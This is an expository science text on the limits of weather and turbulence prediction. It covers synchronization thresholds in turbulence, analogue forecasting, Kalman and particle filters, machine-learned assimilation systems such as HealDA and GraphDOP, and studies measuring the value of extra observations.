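When the coupling strength K is zero, the model runs freely and diverges from the real system. A very large K nearly replaces x′ with the reading, including its noise. *The spectral dynamics and spatial structures of the conditional Lyapunov vector* (2025) explains that synchronization usually requires K to exceed some threshold. When the modeller instead replaces the large motions of a fluid outright, the threshold is the size of the smallest motion they must replace.

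### Recovering small eddies from large ones

In 2005, Yoshida, Yamaguchi and Kaneda tested whether the small eddies in three-dimensional turbulence can be recovered from the large ones. They simulated a turbulent flow, treated it as the truth, and started a second simulation with the same large eddies but different small ones. After every time step, they copied the true large eddies into the second simulation and used its equations to compute the rest. When they copied eddies down to a small enough size, the remaining smaller eddies in the second simulation converged on the true ones.

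Researchers express the threshold as kη, where k is the wavenumber of the smallest motions copied and η is the Kolmogorov length, the size of the smallest eddies that viscosity allows. Yoshida and colleagues found a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to motions about 16 times the Kolmogorov length. *Synchronization of Chaos in Fully-Developed Turbulence* (Lalescu, Meneveau and Eyink, 2012) reports a threshold of 0.15, or about 20 times the Kolmogorov length, in a different kind of flow.

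Inubushi, Saiki and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Data Assimilation in Navier–Stokes Turbulence with Transverse Lyapunov Exponents*, explain the threshold by calculating the average growth rate of a small error confined to the uncopied eddies. If the modeller copies nothing, this rate is the ordinary Lyapunov exponent of the flow. Copying more eddies lowers the rate, which becomes negative when kη passes about 0.2. In their simulations the error didn't shrink at 0.17 or 0.20, but it shrank exponentially at 0.23. They report that earlier studies found the same threshold with nudging and other ways of inserting the data, so it seems to depend on the fluid rather than the method.

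Lalescu and colleagues conclude that a grid 10 to 15 Kolmogorov lengths apart is fine enough to recover everything smaller. In air near the ground, that means a sensor every 5 to 7.5 mm, or between two and eight million sensors per cubic metre. This is at least a thousand times fewer than one for each of the smallest eddies, but still too many to be practical. In one of their examples, the error fell to 0.1 per cent after about 50 turnover times of the smallest eddies, which is about a second in this air. But knowing those eddies would extend a forecast of the larger ones by less than half a second.

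Measurements are not needed at every time step. *Temporally sparse data assimilation for the small-scale reconstruction of turbulence* (2022) describes successful recovery from data arriving at intervals at least ten times the model's time step. In its simulations, and in those of Inubushi and colleagues, the threshold rose slightly as the turbulence became stronger. The simulated turbulence was much weaker than atmospheric turbulence, so the threshold for the atmosphere could be somewhat stricter.

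Recovery requires far fewer measurements in two dimensions than in three. Inubushi and Caulfield (2025), in *Dimensional dependence of synchronisation in turbulence*, simulated a flat fluid stirred by a force that repeats four times across the box. Copying only the motions larger than about the size of the stirring was enough to recover the rest. Those motions amount to fewer than 50 of the several thousand numbers the simulation tracked. They suggest that this threshold size doesn't depend on viscosity in two dimensions. In three dimensions it remains close to the size of the smallest eddies, so stronger turbulence requires more measurements. *Synchronization of Low Reynolds Number Plane Couette Turbulence* (2021) notes that, by Kolmogorov's theory, the number of motions in a three-dimensional flow grows as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number therefore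 means about 180 times as many motions.

The difference probably arises because in three dimensions the small eddies turn over fastest and generate much of the chaos, so measuring the large eddies isn't enough to determine how the small ones move. The two-dimensional flow has a steep energy spectrum, and its small eddies mostly follow the large ones. The atmosphere's large weather systems also have a steep spectrum, which may help explain why measuring them does much to determine slightly smaller motions. This is an inference from a very simple flow, though, and the threshold can also depend on how a fluid is driven. An earlier study had reported that rotation makes synchronization easier, but *The conditional Lyapunov exponents and synchronisation of rotating turbulent flows* (2023) finds that it doesn't do so under every kind of forcing.

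### When a finite number of measurements is enough

Mathematicians have proved a version of this for two-dimensional flow. A set of large motions is called determining if any two solutions that converge on those motions must also converge on everything else. Olson and Titi proved in 2003 that, for any given viscosity and forcing, there is a finite cutoff beyond which copying the larger motions from one solution into another makes the smaller ones converge exponentially. The theorem gives a number of measurements that is sufficient but may be more than necessary. Lalescu and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had proved that a related structure, called an inertial manifold, exists for three-dimensional flow. The evidence for synchronization in three dimensions comes mainly from simulations.

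Both the theorem and most of the simulations assume exact equations and error-free measurements of the large motions at every moment. With real sensors, errors in the data and the model limit how reliable the recovered eddies can be.

### Records of the past in place of a model

An observer without equations can search the record for a past state that closely resembles the present one and predict that the system will evolve as it did then. Meteorologists call this analogue forecasting. According to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012), weather forecasters worked this way informally until the First World War, using their memory of similar weather maps.

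Lorenz tested the idea in 1969 by looking for close matches among weather states at three pressure levels from 1963 to 1967. He paired states from about the same time of year in different years. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* reports that he found no truly good match among more than 400,000 pairs. The closest pair still differed by more than half as much as an average pair.

A result called Kac's lemma, from the mathematician Mark Kac, explains why good matches are so rare. If a system spends a fraction p of its time in some region of the state space, its average wait between visits to that region is 1/p. The fraction of time that it spends within a distance ε of a given state is proportional to (ε/L)ᴰ, where L is the typical range of the variables and D is the attractor's dimension. The record must be at least as long as the average wait:

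record needed ∝ (L/ε)ᴰ

Cecconi and colleagues tested this on Lorenz's ring of linked variables. Oddly, with their settings, the 21-variable ring has a much lower-dimensional attractor than the 20-variable one. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) gives how long a record each ring needs.

| Ring | Attractor's dimension | Record for a 1% match | Increase needed for a 0.1% match |
|---|---|---|---|
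| 21 variables | 3.1 | about 100 states | about 1,300 times |
| 20 variables | 6.6 | at least a billion states | about 4 million times |

Both rings are chaotic, so chaos can't explain the difference. Cecconi and colleagues show that the same obstacle exists in a non-chaotic chain of oscillators. When the equations are unknown, the number of active degrees of freedom limits prediction, because the observer runs out of examples before errors have time to grow.

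Delay embedding supplies the unmeasured variables, but the observer still has to find a past list of measurements that matches the present one. The length of record this requires depends on the attractor's dimension, just as it does when every variable is measured.

For the atmosphere, this requirement is impossible to meet. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two large-scale flow patterns that match to within observational error over an area the size of the Northern Hemisphere, as NOAA's climate website explains in *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*. A match over the whole globe would take even longer, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. With a century of data, forecasters can expect close matches only over small areas or for two or three broad patterns.

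Popovich compared how long it takes to find a match with how long an observer, a model that corrects itself with each new reading, takes to settle. In the Lorenz system, finding a past list within a fifth of x's typical variation took 222 steps on average. Matching to a tenth took 607 steps, and to a twentieth 1,636. Extrapolated to one part in a million, finding a match would take about 2 trillion steps, compared with 107 for the observer to settle. This exaggerates the observer's advantage, as Popovich partly acknowledges. The matching tolerance is the distance between two lists, while the observer's tolerance is how close its correction factor is to its final value, so an observer that has settled may not estimate x, y and z to one part in a million.

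### Where past records work

Analogue forecasting works when few degrees of freedom matter to the forecast. Tides are the best example. Laplace worked out the governing equations, but the shape of the coast makes them hard to solve. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin showed that 10 or 20 regular cycles, fitted to past water levels at a port, predict the tide there well. Later studies found that tidal records behave as if they had an attractor of only three to four dimensions. The water's many small eddies barely affect the height of the tide.

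Cecconi and colleagues studied a model with slow, large variables and fast, small ones. The full attractor had a dimension of about ten, but for rough matches the effective dimension was about three. A mediocre match for the whole system can therefore be good enough to forecast its slow part. This may explain why a few large ocean features are so useful for predicting El Niño, though according to NOAA's website, forecasts based on matching past events still have a wide spread.

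A short record can also make a complicated system look simple. In the 1980s several researchers announced low-dimensional attractors in climate data, but the findings didn't hold up. Popovich shows how this happens by running a standard procedure on pure noise, which has no attractor. The procedure gave a dimension of about eight, however much noise Popovich used. A better test compares forecasts from the real record with forecasts from a scrambled copy that keeps the same cycles but destroys any rule linking one value to the next. For a chaotic laser, scrambling made the forecast errors about four times larger, so the record contained a usable rule. For monthly sunspot counts, scrambling made little difference, and the low dimension calculated from them was probably spurious.

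### What learned models have achieved

Neural networks now forecast the weather from data alone after training on about 40 years of it, although van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years suggested that nobody could. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give several reasons. Analogue forecasting needs a near-identical past state, whereas a network fits a smooth rule to all of its examples and can apply it to states not among them. It can also learn from similar events in other regions. Coarse training data help too, because they slow the growth of errors. Van den Dool's estimate still applies to finding a matching past state, but a forecast doesn't require one.

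Learned models can also reproduce a system's chaotic behavior. In the system Hassanzadeh and colleagues used, errors grow at the same average rate in the slow and fast variables, and the network trained on full detail reproduced that rate fairly well. Even the networks trained on less detail were sensitive to their starting conditions.

Synchronization seems to affect how easily a network can learn turbulence. Inubushi and colleagues describe work in which a network had little difficulty modelling motions below the threshold size. This makes sense if the larger motions determine the smaller ones, because the network then has to learn a definite relationship rather than a range of possible outcomes.

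A better model, learned or derived from physics, lets an observer measure fewer variables and adds less error to the forecast. But even in an exact model of a chaotic system, errors in the starting state grow. If an observer of the Lorenz system had the exact equations and a sensor for x, synchronization would recover y and z with an error proportional to the sensor's. Once the readings stop and the forecast begins, that error grows as fast as it would if the observer had measured all three variables. Since the equations are already exact, only a more accurate sensor could lengthen the forecast.

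## Combining observations with a forecast in systems with very many variables

An observer who nudges a model towards a sensor's readings has to decide how hard to pull. In data assimilation, forecasters choose the strength by comparing the uncertainty of the forecast with that of the readings. They work in a cycle:

1. Run the model from the last estimate of the state up to the time of the new observations. Meteorologists call this short forecast the background.
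2. Calculate what each instrument would have read if the background were exactly right, and subtract that from the actual reading.
3. Correct the background by a share of each difference. The share is large where the background is uncertain and the instrument is accurate.
4. Start the next forecast from the corrected state, and repeat.

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) write in *HealDA* that every six hours, a weather service typically combines its background forecast with millions of readings from satellites, aircraft, balloons, radar and ground stations.

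### One temperature and one thermometer

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the standard formula for the correction in 1960. Suppose the background temperature is 20°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 23°C. The formula uses the squares of the typical errors, called variances, which are 4 and 1. The share of the difference to apply is

K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

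The new estimate is therefore 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4°C. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, so its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either source alone.

If errors double before the next reading, the variance grows fourfold to 3.2. Model errors might add another 0.8, which brings the variance back to 4, so the next reading gets the same weight as the last one. The typical error of the estimate therefore stays at about 0.9 degrees however long the cycle runs. Even with a perfect model, it would settle at 0.87 degrees, which matches the 13 per cent gain from old readings calculated earlier.

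More frequent readings help much more. If errors double in a day and a reading arrives every six hours, the error settles at about 0.54 degrees with a perfect model. Each new reading gets a weight of only 0.29, because the background already contains most of the information from earlier readings.

The same method also corrects the forecast for places that have no instrument. Suppose a nearby town has no thermometer, and its background error also has a variance of 4. The two towns' errors tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 3. The temperature estimate for the second town then moves by 3 / (4 + 1) = 0.6 of the 3-degree difference between the reading and the forecast in the first town, or 1.8 degrees. Its error variance falls from 4 to 2.2.

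### Scaling up to millions of variables

A full Kalman filter needs a variance for every variable and a covariance for every pair of variables. *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model* (2026) puts the number of variables and observations in global systems at tens of millions. Even with ten million variables, the filter would have to store about 50 trillion distinct numbers, and carrying them forward exactly would take roughly ten million model runs per cycle. As *Comparing an Ensemble Kalman Filter to a 4DVAR Data Assimilation System* (2026) notes, weather services can use the Kalman filter only in reduced forms.

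Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, turns the update into a search for the lowest value of a cost. For the thermometer, the cost of a proposed temperature x is

J(x) = (x − 20)² / (2 × 4) + (x − 23)² / (2 × 1)

The lowest cost is at x = 22.4, the same answer as Kalman's. *DAMBench* (2025) gives the full version, which covers all the observations in a window of several hours:

J(x₀) = ½ (x₀ − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − x_b) + ½ Σ (y − H(M(x₀)))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(M(x₀)))

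Here x₀ is a proposed state at the start of the window, x_b is the background, and B is its table of variances and covariances. H converts the model's state into what an instrument would read, and R holds the variances of the instruments' errors. M runs the model forward to the time of each observation y, so a satellite image taken at the end of the window can correct the state at its start.

To minimize the misfit, a computer works backwards through the model to calculate how each starting number affects it, then adjusts all the numbers and tries again. Vonich and Hakim did much the same with GraphCast, but fitted weather that had not yet happened when the forecast began. Because repeated runs of the full model take a lot of computing, weather services solve a series of simpler problems that treat the effects of small changes as proportional to their size (*Variational Data-Consistent Assimilation*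 (2025)).

An ensemble Kalman filter replaces the huge table with an ensemble of perhaps 50 or 100 forecasts. If the forecasts that are too warm in one town are usually too warm in the next, the filter treats the two errors as linked. But small samples also produce links by chance. Among 50 forecasts, two unrelated errors typically show a correlation of about 0.14, so a reading in Paris would slightly alter the wind over Peru, and millions of such false corrections add up. Forecasters therefore use localization, which weakens or removes links between distant places, including real ones.

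Many services combine the two methods. According to *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026), ECMWF produced the ERA5 reanalysis with 4D-Var and used a ten-member ensemble to estimate how the background errors varied with the weather. Gupta and colleagues cite ECMWF figures of about 5,000 node-hours a day for its assimilation (one node-hour is one computer in the cluster running for an hour), or about 40 per cent of the computing they count for its operational forecasts.

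### What a bell curve leaves out

Kalman's formula gives the complete answer only if the errors have a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and the model and instruments respond in proportion to changes in the state. The methods that weather services use rely on versions of these assumptions. They work reasonably well while errors are small, because chaos then stretches the bell curve without bending it much.

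The Kalman update fails when a forecast has split between very different outcomes. Suppose an ensemble of the Lorenz system has divided evenly between the two lobes, with x near either 8 or −8, and a sensor with a typical error of 4 reads x = 2. The Kalman update uses only the ensemble's average of 0 and its variance of 64, so it gives an estimate of 1.6 with a typical error of 3.6. That places the system between the lobes, where none of the forecasts put it. Given the same reading, x is actually near 8 with a probability of 88 per cent and near −8 with a probability of 12 per cent.

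The same problem arises when a thunderstorm may or may not form. 4D-Var can handle some nonlinearity in the equations, but *DAMBench* notes that it returns a single best estimate, not a distribution of possible states.

### Weighting trial states by their fit

A particle filter avoids the Gaussian assumption. The forecaster runs many trial states, or particles, through the full model. When observations arrive, the forecaster weights each trial state in proportion to the probability of those readings if that state were the true one. The forecaster then draws a new set of trial states, copying the heavily weighted ones and dropping most of the others, and continues the forecast. In the Lorenz example, the weights would give the correct split of 88 to 12.

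With enough trial states, a particle filter can get arbitrarily close to the exact answer. Rebeschini and van Handel (2013), in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?*, explain that the error falls as C/√N, where N is the number of trial states. The constant C usually doesn't grow with time, so the filter can run indefinitely. It works extremely well for tracking a vehicle, whose state is a handful of numbers. But C typically grows exponentially with the dimension of the system, and they call particle filters "essentially useless" for problems as complex as weather forecasting.

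### Why one trial state takes nearly all the weight

Suppose every variable has a background error and an instrument error, each of typical size 1, and all the errors are independent. A reading that differs from a trial state by 1 multiplies that state's weight by exp(−½), or about 0.61. A difference of 2 multiplies it by about 0.14. The weight after many readings is the product of these factors, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

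Each reading makes that sum vary more from one trial state to another. On average, a reading adds 2.5 to τ², the variance of the logarithm of the weight, according to the formula in Snyder's review, *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*. A trial state whose log weight is one standard deviation above the mean has exp(τ) times the weight of one at the mean.

| Independent readings | τ | Advantage of a fairly good trial state over a middling one |
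|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 150 times |
| 40 | 10 | about 22,000 times |
| 160 | 20 | about 490 million times |

When the ensemble is large but τ is much larger than √(ln N), Snyder's review gives an estimate of the largest weight, w:

average of 1/w ≈ 1 + √(2 ln N) / τ

With 160 readings and 1,000 trial states, this is about 1.19, so the best-fitting state typically has about 84 per cent of the weight. A million trial states would lower its share only to about 79 per cent. Snyder also ran 1,000 tests on a similar system, each with 1,000 trial states. With 160 variables, the largest weight was close to 1 in more than 400 of the tests.

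The winning state may still be a poor one. In the example with 160 variables, even the closest of 1,000 random trial states is typically off by about 1.2 in each variable, compared with 1 for the raw readings and 0.7 for a Kalman update. After the copying step, most ensemble members are copies of this poor state, and their agreement makes the forecast look far more certain than it is.

*Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) proved that this collapse is general in Gaussian systems, where the largest weight approaches 1 unless the ensemble grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (Snyder, Bengtsson, Bickel and Anderson, 2008) found that the required ensemble grows exponentially with τ², the variance of the log-likelihood, and not with the number of variables as such.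 In its example, where each of 200 independent variables has its own reading, the filter needs at least 10¹¹ trial states, each requiring a complete forecast. On average, every 18 additional variables multiply the requirement by ten. At that rate, 2,000 variables would need about 10¹¹⁰ trial states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### More observations make it worse

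*What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (2015) explains that the total τ² is a sum over the observations, so with millions of readings even modest contributions add up to a very large number. More accurate instruments also raise τ², and can therefore cause a particle filter to fail. In the example, reducing the typical error of each reading from 1 to 0.5 raises that reading's contribution to τ² from 2.5 to 28.

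Accurate readings can make the estimate worse because the forecaster draws the trial states before seeing them. If each of 200 readings rules out half of the plausible range of a different variable, only one trial state in 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, agrees with all of them. Accurate readings narrow the possible states to a tiny region of the state space, and none of the trial states is in it. A Kalman update avoids this by moving every member of its ensemble towards the readings.

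Some methods give up information to keep the filter working. The method in *Improving particle filter performance by smoothing observations* (2017) blurs the fine detail in the readings before calculating the weights, which lowers τ². The estimate becomes less certain at small scales but stays accurate at large ones, which matter most for the forecast. *A Stable Particle Filter in High-Dimensions* (2014) notes that a particle filter can work even with infinitely many variables, as long as the observations contain only a small, finite amount of information.

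### Drawing better trial states

Another remedy is to use the new readings to choose where each trial state goes next, and to weight each state by how well its previous position predicted those readings. Specialists call this the optimal proposal. According to Snyder's review, this name is misleading, because the method is optimal only in making the weights as equal as possible for given earlier states.

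In a system where each variable keeps its old value plus a random kick as large as the instrument error, his formulas give a τ² of 8 per reading for an ordinary particle filter and 0.875 for one with the optimal proposal. The same ensemble could therefore handle about nine times as many readings, but the number of trial states needed would still grow exponentially.

The gain comes entirely from the random kicks, which leave the forecaster some freedom over where each trial state goes. If the equations are exact and contain no randomness, each trial state has only one possible future and the two methods have the same τ², so this remedy does not help with an idealised chaotic system and a perfect model.

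### Dividing the problem into regions

A thermometer in Paris reveals almost nothing about the present weather in Peru, so there is little reason to let it decide which trial states for Peru survive. Rebeschini and van Handel analysed the simplest filter built on this idea. It divides the map into blocks, weights each block using only the readings inside it, and assembles new states from blocks that may come from different trial states. Their rough estimate of the error is

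error ≈ exp(−width of block) + exp(number of sites in block) / √N

The first part is the error from ignoring readings outside the block, and the second is the ordinary sampling error. Neither depends on the size of the whole map. They proved a bound of this form that holds for any number of blocks and for as long as the filter runs. This was the first rigorous evidence that a particle filter can avoid the exponential growth.

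The bound is much less encouraging for practical use. Taken at face value, the rough estimate requires about 66 million trial states to reduce the second part of the bound to 1 for a block of three by three sites, and about 5 × 10²¹ for a block of five by five. The real constants may be more favorable, but small blocks leave out a lot of relevant information, and cutting a weather front at a block's edge produces a combined state that no model would generate. Rebeschini and van Handel acknowledge that errors are larger near the edges and describe their result as a proof of concept.

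The proof also requires a good deal of randomness in the system. The probability of each possible next value at a site must stay within fixed, fairly tight limits whatever the current state is. A nearly deterministic weather model doesn't meet this condition, because its current state almost determines the next one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the systems for which chaos is the main difficulty.

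Another way to shrink the problem is to correct only the directions in which errors grow. The atmospheric models described earlier had between 28 and 102 such directions, among a thousand or more variables. At the rate in the 2008 example, correcting 100 independent directions would take a few hundred thousand trial states, far more than the roughly 50 forecasts in today's ensembles. That number might become feasible with models that need very little computation, but a more detailed model has more of these directions and would need many more trial states.

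### Learning the correction from past data

Since 2024, several groups have trained neural networks to replace the assimilation step or to forecast directly from observations, which takes far less computing. *Aardvark weather* (2024), which appeared in Nature in 2025, reports producing a full global forecast from observations in about one second on four graphics processors. According to the paper, assimilation and forecasting with ECMWF's physics-based system take about 1,000 node-hours.

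HealDA, which Gupta and colleagues built at Nvidia with American government scientists, does only the assimilation. It takes some ten million readings from a 24-hour window and estimates the global state on a grid of about 100 km in under a second, without a background forecast. Gupta and colleagues ran existing AI weather models from its estimates and compared the forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The table gives the typical error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, converted to metres.

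| System | At the start | After 1 day | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark | 6.3 | 9.5 | 46 |
| HealDA with the AI model FourCastNet3 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 33 |
| ECMWF's ensemble | 2.7 | 4.8 | 29 |

The comparison is rough because the tests covered different years and grids, and Gupta and colleagues read Aardvark's scores off a graph. Aardvark's single forecast is also at a disadvantage against ensemble averages. The scores also measure distance from ERA5, which is itself an estimate.

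HealDA's forecasts trail ECMWF's by less than a day of lead time. Their errors grew at about the same rate as in forecasts started from ERA5, so nearly all of the gap came from larger initial errors. This matches the logarithmic rule, which predicts that if errors double in about a day, starting with 1.8 times the error shortens lead time by about 20 hours. Gupta and colleagues estimate that a full day of lead time takes about a decade of traditional model development to gain.

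HealDA did much better on years it had trained on than on new ones, mostly in its estimates of the largest weather patterns. Its developers attribute this gap to a shortage of training data. Twenty years of data contain only 7,300 days, and neighbouring days are alike, so the network could partly memorise them. They think the best remedy is more training data, and cite a climate model whose overfitting fell sharply when its training record grew from 10 simulated years to 100.

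ECMWF is developing a more radical system, GraphDOP, which never estimates the state on a grid in the usual way. It learns to predict the next 12 hours of instrument readings from the previous 12, without reanalysis data. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) compared it with ECMWF's physics-based model, run at the same resolution, for June 2022. In the upper air over the northern middle latitudes, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the physics-based model was more accurate. Near the ground, GraphDOP did better. Its initial error for air temperature was 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics-based model. Its temperature forecasts remained more accurate until day four, and its wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days.

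The test covered only one summer month, and Boucher and colleagues report larger errors in winter. Part of the advantage near the ground may come from learning the quirks of individual weather stations, which the physics-based model's coarse grid smooths over. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues said in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (April 2026) that GraphDOP's errors still grew faster than those of traditional forecasts.

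Other results are more favourable to the learned systems. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports that its forecasts, which start from its own estimate of the state, beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 91 per cent of the measures tested. The developers made that comparison themselves, and Gupta and colleagues show that seemingly minor scoring choices can shift a system's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours.

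Weather services still use conventional assimilation. ECMWF's operational AI model starts from a 4D-Var estimate, as do most others. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's model of the same name, which runs operationally and combines ECMWF's estimate with satellite images about an hour old. The newest ECMWF estimate available is always 6 to 12 hours old, so the images let Google issue a better forecast every hour, with the clearest gains at short range and for rain.

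Generative models may eventually recover what the Gaussian methods lose. A network trained on past weather learns which states are plausible, and a forecaster can then steer it towards states that fit the new readings (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026)). Each run produces a different possible state, as a particle filter should, but the readings guide each run from the start. By early 2026, researchers had tested this on real station data only for limited regions. Global tests had used simulated observations, because predicting what a satellite would measure is much harder than predicting a thermometer reading.

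### Computation or missing information

Particle filters collapse because they lack computation. The observations contain the information needed, and a correct answer exists, but finding it by guessing states at random takes too many guesses. Better algorithms already avoid much of that computation, and a more intelligent designer could probably avoid more.

The thermometer example has the other kind of limit. With one reading per doubling time, a perfect model and bell-shaped errors, Kalman's formula uses all the information in the readings and still leaves an error of 0.87 degrees, so even a superintelligence could do no better with the same readings.

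Weather forecasting is somewhere between these cases, and nobody has measured exactly where. Boucher and colleagues say that ERA5's assimilation used less than 5 per cent of the available observations, which suggests that better methods could extract much more information, though much of the unused data is probably redundant. Craig and Selz estimate that better assimilation could add about four days to forecasts. That would be a large gain from computation alone, but no system has come close to achieving it.

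For weeks at a time in 2022, HealDA's test year, data from some of its microwave satellite sensors were missing. The network and the computer were unchanged, but errors in most variables rose by 5 to 10 per cent, and the error in the height of the pressure surfaces became more erratic. A system that carried a background forecast forward would have lost less accuracy at first because it could draw on older readings. Growing errors would eventually have made those readings worthless, and no amount of computing could have replaced them.

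## What extra observations have added to real forecasts

The useful length of forecasts for large weather systems has grown by about one day per decade. Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten days, and 30 years earlier it was seven. Hurricane forecasts have improved at a similar rate. In 2016, the US National Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm paths had a smaller average error than its two-day forecasts in 1990.

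Observations, models and data assimilation all improved over those decades, so the record alone can't show how much each contributed. Running a single modern forecasting system over decades of archived observations helps separate their effects. The model and assimilation method stay the same, so any trend in accuracy comes from the observations or the weather itself. Magnusson and Källén (2013) compared such forecasts with those ECMWF issued at the time. They attributed most of the gain to better models and assimilation and a smaller part to the growth in observations. These contributions overlap, because weather services needed better assimilation methods to make much use of some instruments, including satellites that were already measuring the atmosphere in the 1980s.

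The Southern Hemisphere is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, so satellites should help most there. Zhang and colleagues point out that forecasts there were once worse than in the Northern Hemisphere and are now almost as good. Linsenmeier and Shrader (2026), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, find no such convergence. They checked ECMWF's forecasts from 1985 to 2020 against thermometers on land, whereas earlier studies checked them against ECMWF's own analysis. They suspect that forecasts and analyses grew more alike as both relied more on the same satellite data. Both findings could be correct, because the earlier comparison used pressure patterns about 5.5 km up and theirs used air temperature near the ground.

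### Removing observations on purpose

Observing-system experiments, like those that left out the Pacific buoys, give more direct evidence. McNally, Bonavita and Thépaut (2014) ran one for Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west and struck New Jersey in October 2012. ECMWF had predicted the turn days in advance. Without data from polar-orbiting satellites, which supplied about 90 per cent of the observations, the same system gave no useful warning four to five days ahead. It forecast that the storm would stay well out at sea and then come ashore in Maine a day late. Leaving out the geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, shifted the forecast timing only slightly.

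Aircraft reports improve forecasts mainly at the heights where aircraft fly. In an ECMWF test in 2019, removing all aircraft reports made short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising altitude up to 15 per cent worse. In spring 2020 the pandemic grounded most airliners, and the number of reports fell by well over half. Ingleby and colleagues (2021) found the effect on actual forecasts hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. Other instruments made up for part of the loss.

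Linsenmeier and Shrader conclude from such experiments that satellites have become by far the most important source of data. Weather balloons and land stations still improve forecasts, especially for the first few days.

Testing observing networks by removing them requires a complete rerun for each network removed. Weather services also calculate forecast-sensitivity scores, which measure how much each reading reduced or increased the error in a short forecast. To do this, they run a version of the model backwards from the error to the readings that influenced it. *Impact of GPS Radio Occultation Measurements in the ECMWF System* (Cardinali and Healy, 2013) used this method.

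Suppose that without any new readings, tomorrow's forecast for a city would be 4 degrees too cold. Two readings then change the forecast's starting state, with reading A warming the forecast by 2 degrees and reading B cooling it by half a degree. The forecast is now 2.5 degrees too cold, and its squared error has fallen from 16 to 6.25. The method multiplies each reading's effect on the forecast by 6.5, the sum of the old and new errors. This gives reading A a credit of 13 and reading B a penalty of 3.25, for a net credit of 9.75, which equals the actual drop in squared error.

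An accurate reading can still make a forecast worse, because assimilation uses typical relationships between errors to correct neighbouring places, and those relationships may not hold on a particular day. Gelaro and colleagues (2010) compared estimates of the effect of readings in several forecasting systems and found that only a small majority improved the forecast. The benefit of observations therefore comes from millions of readings that help slightly more often than they harm.

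A sensitivity score measures how much a reading contributes when all the other readings are also used, usually for a forecast of about a day. A removal experiment also shows how well the remaining instruments compensate, and it can track the effect for many days. Removing a network with a large score can therefore do little damage to the forecast.

### What happens when soundings multiply

Radio occultation provides the best evidence on diminishing returns because the number of measurements has grown so much. A receiver on a satellite in low orbit picks up the signal from a GPS or other navigation satellite as that satellite sinks behind the Earth's edge. The atmosphere bends the signal, and the bending shows the temperature and humidity at each height. Each pass gives one sounding, a vertical profile of the air.

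In 2013 Florian Harnisch and colleagues at ECMWF tested the effect of increasing GNSS radio occultation soundings from under 3,000 a day to as many as 128,000. They added simulated soundings to the real data from six weeks in the summer of 2008 and measured how much an ensemble of ten assimilations narrowed. The team's summary, *Scaling of GNSS radio occultation impact with observation number* (Healy, 2013), reports that 16,000 soundings a day gave about half the benefit of 128,000.

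The benefit kept growing up to 128,000 soundings a day, which at first surprised the team. Part of the gain comes from averaging, which helps even when the extra soundings reveal nothing new about the weather. To test whether the extra soundings did more than this, the team doubled the assumed error variance of each one. If the extra soundings had only repeated existing information, 64,000 with the doubled variance would have helped only as much as 32,000 with the original variance. The 64,000 helped more, so the extra soundings were also filling gaps in coverage. Even with 128,000 a day, soundings made in the same hour are about 300 km apart on average.

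The team acknowledged that the simulation generated its soundings from ECMWF's own estimates of the weather, so they contained no new information about the real atmosphere. The ensemble narrowed because the system assumed that the soundings were accurate and their errors independent. Real data later supported the method in at least one region. Lonitz and Healy (2021) studied about 9,000 extra real soundings a day and found that in the tropics, at a height of about 16 km, the ensemble narrowed in proportion to the fall in actual forecast error.

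An international project called ROMEX then collected about 35,000 real soundings a day from government and commercial satellites for the autumn of 2022, roughly three times what American forecasters normally received. In *Impact Study of Increased Radio Occultation Observations during the ROMEX Period*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran a US forecasting model for one month with different numbers of these soundings. Compared with using none, 20,000 a day cut the error in six-hour temperature forecasts about 12 km up by 5.3 per cent, and 35,000 cut it by 6.8 per cent. The gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of soundings and showed no sign of levelling off.

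These gains add little forecast time. If errors double every two days, a 5.3 per cent reduction in error adds about four hours and a 6.8 per cent reduction about five, so the last 15,000 soundings a day added about one hour. If soundings were the only source of information and their errors were independent, the square-root rule would predict a 24 per cent smaller error from the same increase. The actual gain was smaller because other instruments and the background forecast already provided most of what the extra soundings measured.

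The effect also faded as the forecasts went on. In the tropics and the Northern Hemisphere, going from 8,000 to 20,000 soundings improved the starting temperatures by more than 8 per cent at the height with the largest gain, but improved the five-day forecast by less than 1 per cent. The system left out some important infrared satellite instruments, so the soundings may have helped more than they would in a full operational system.

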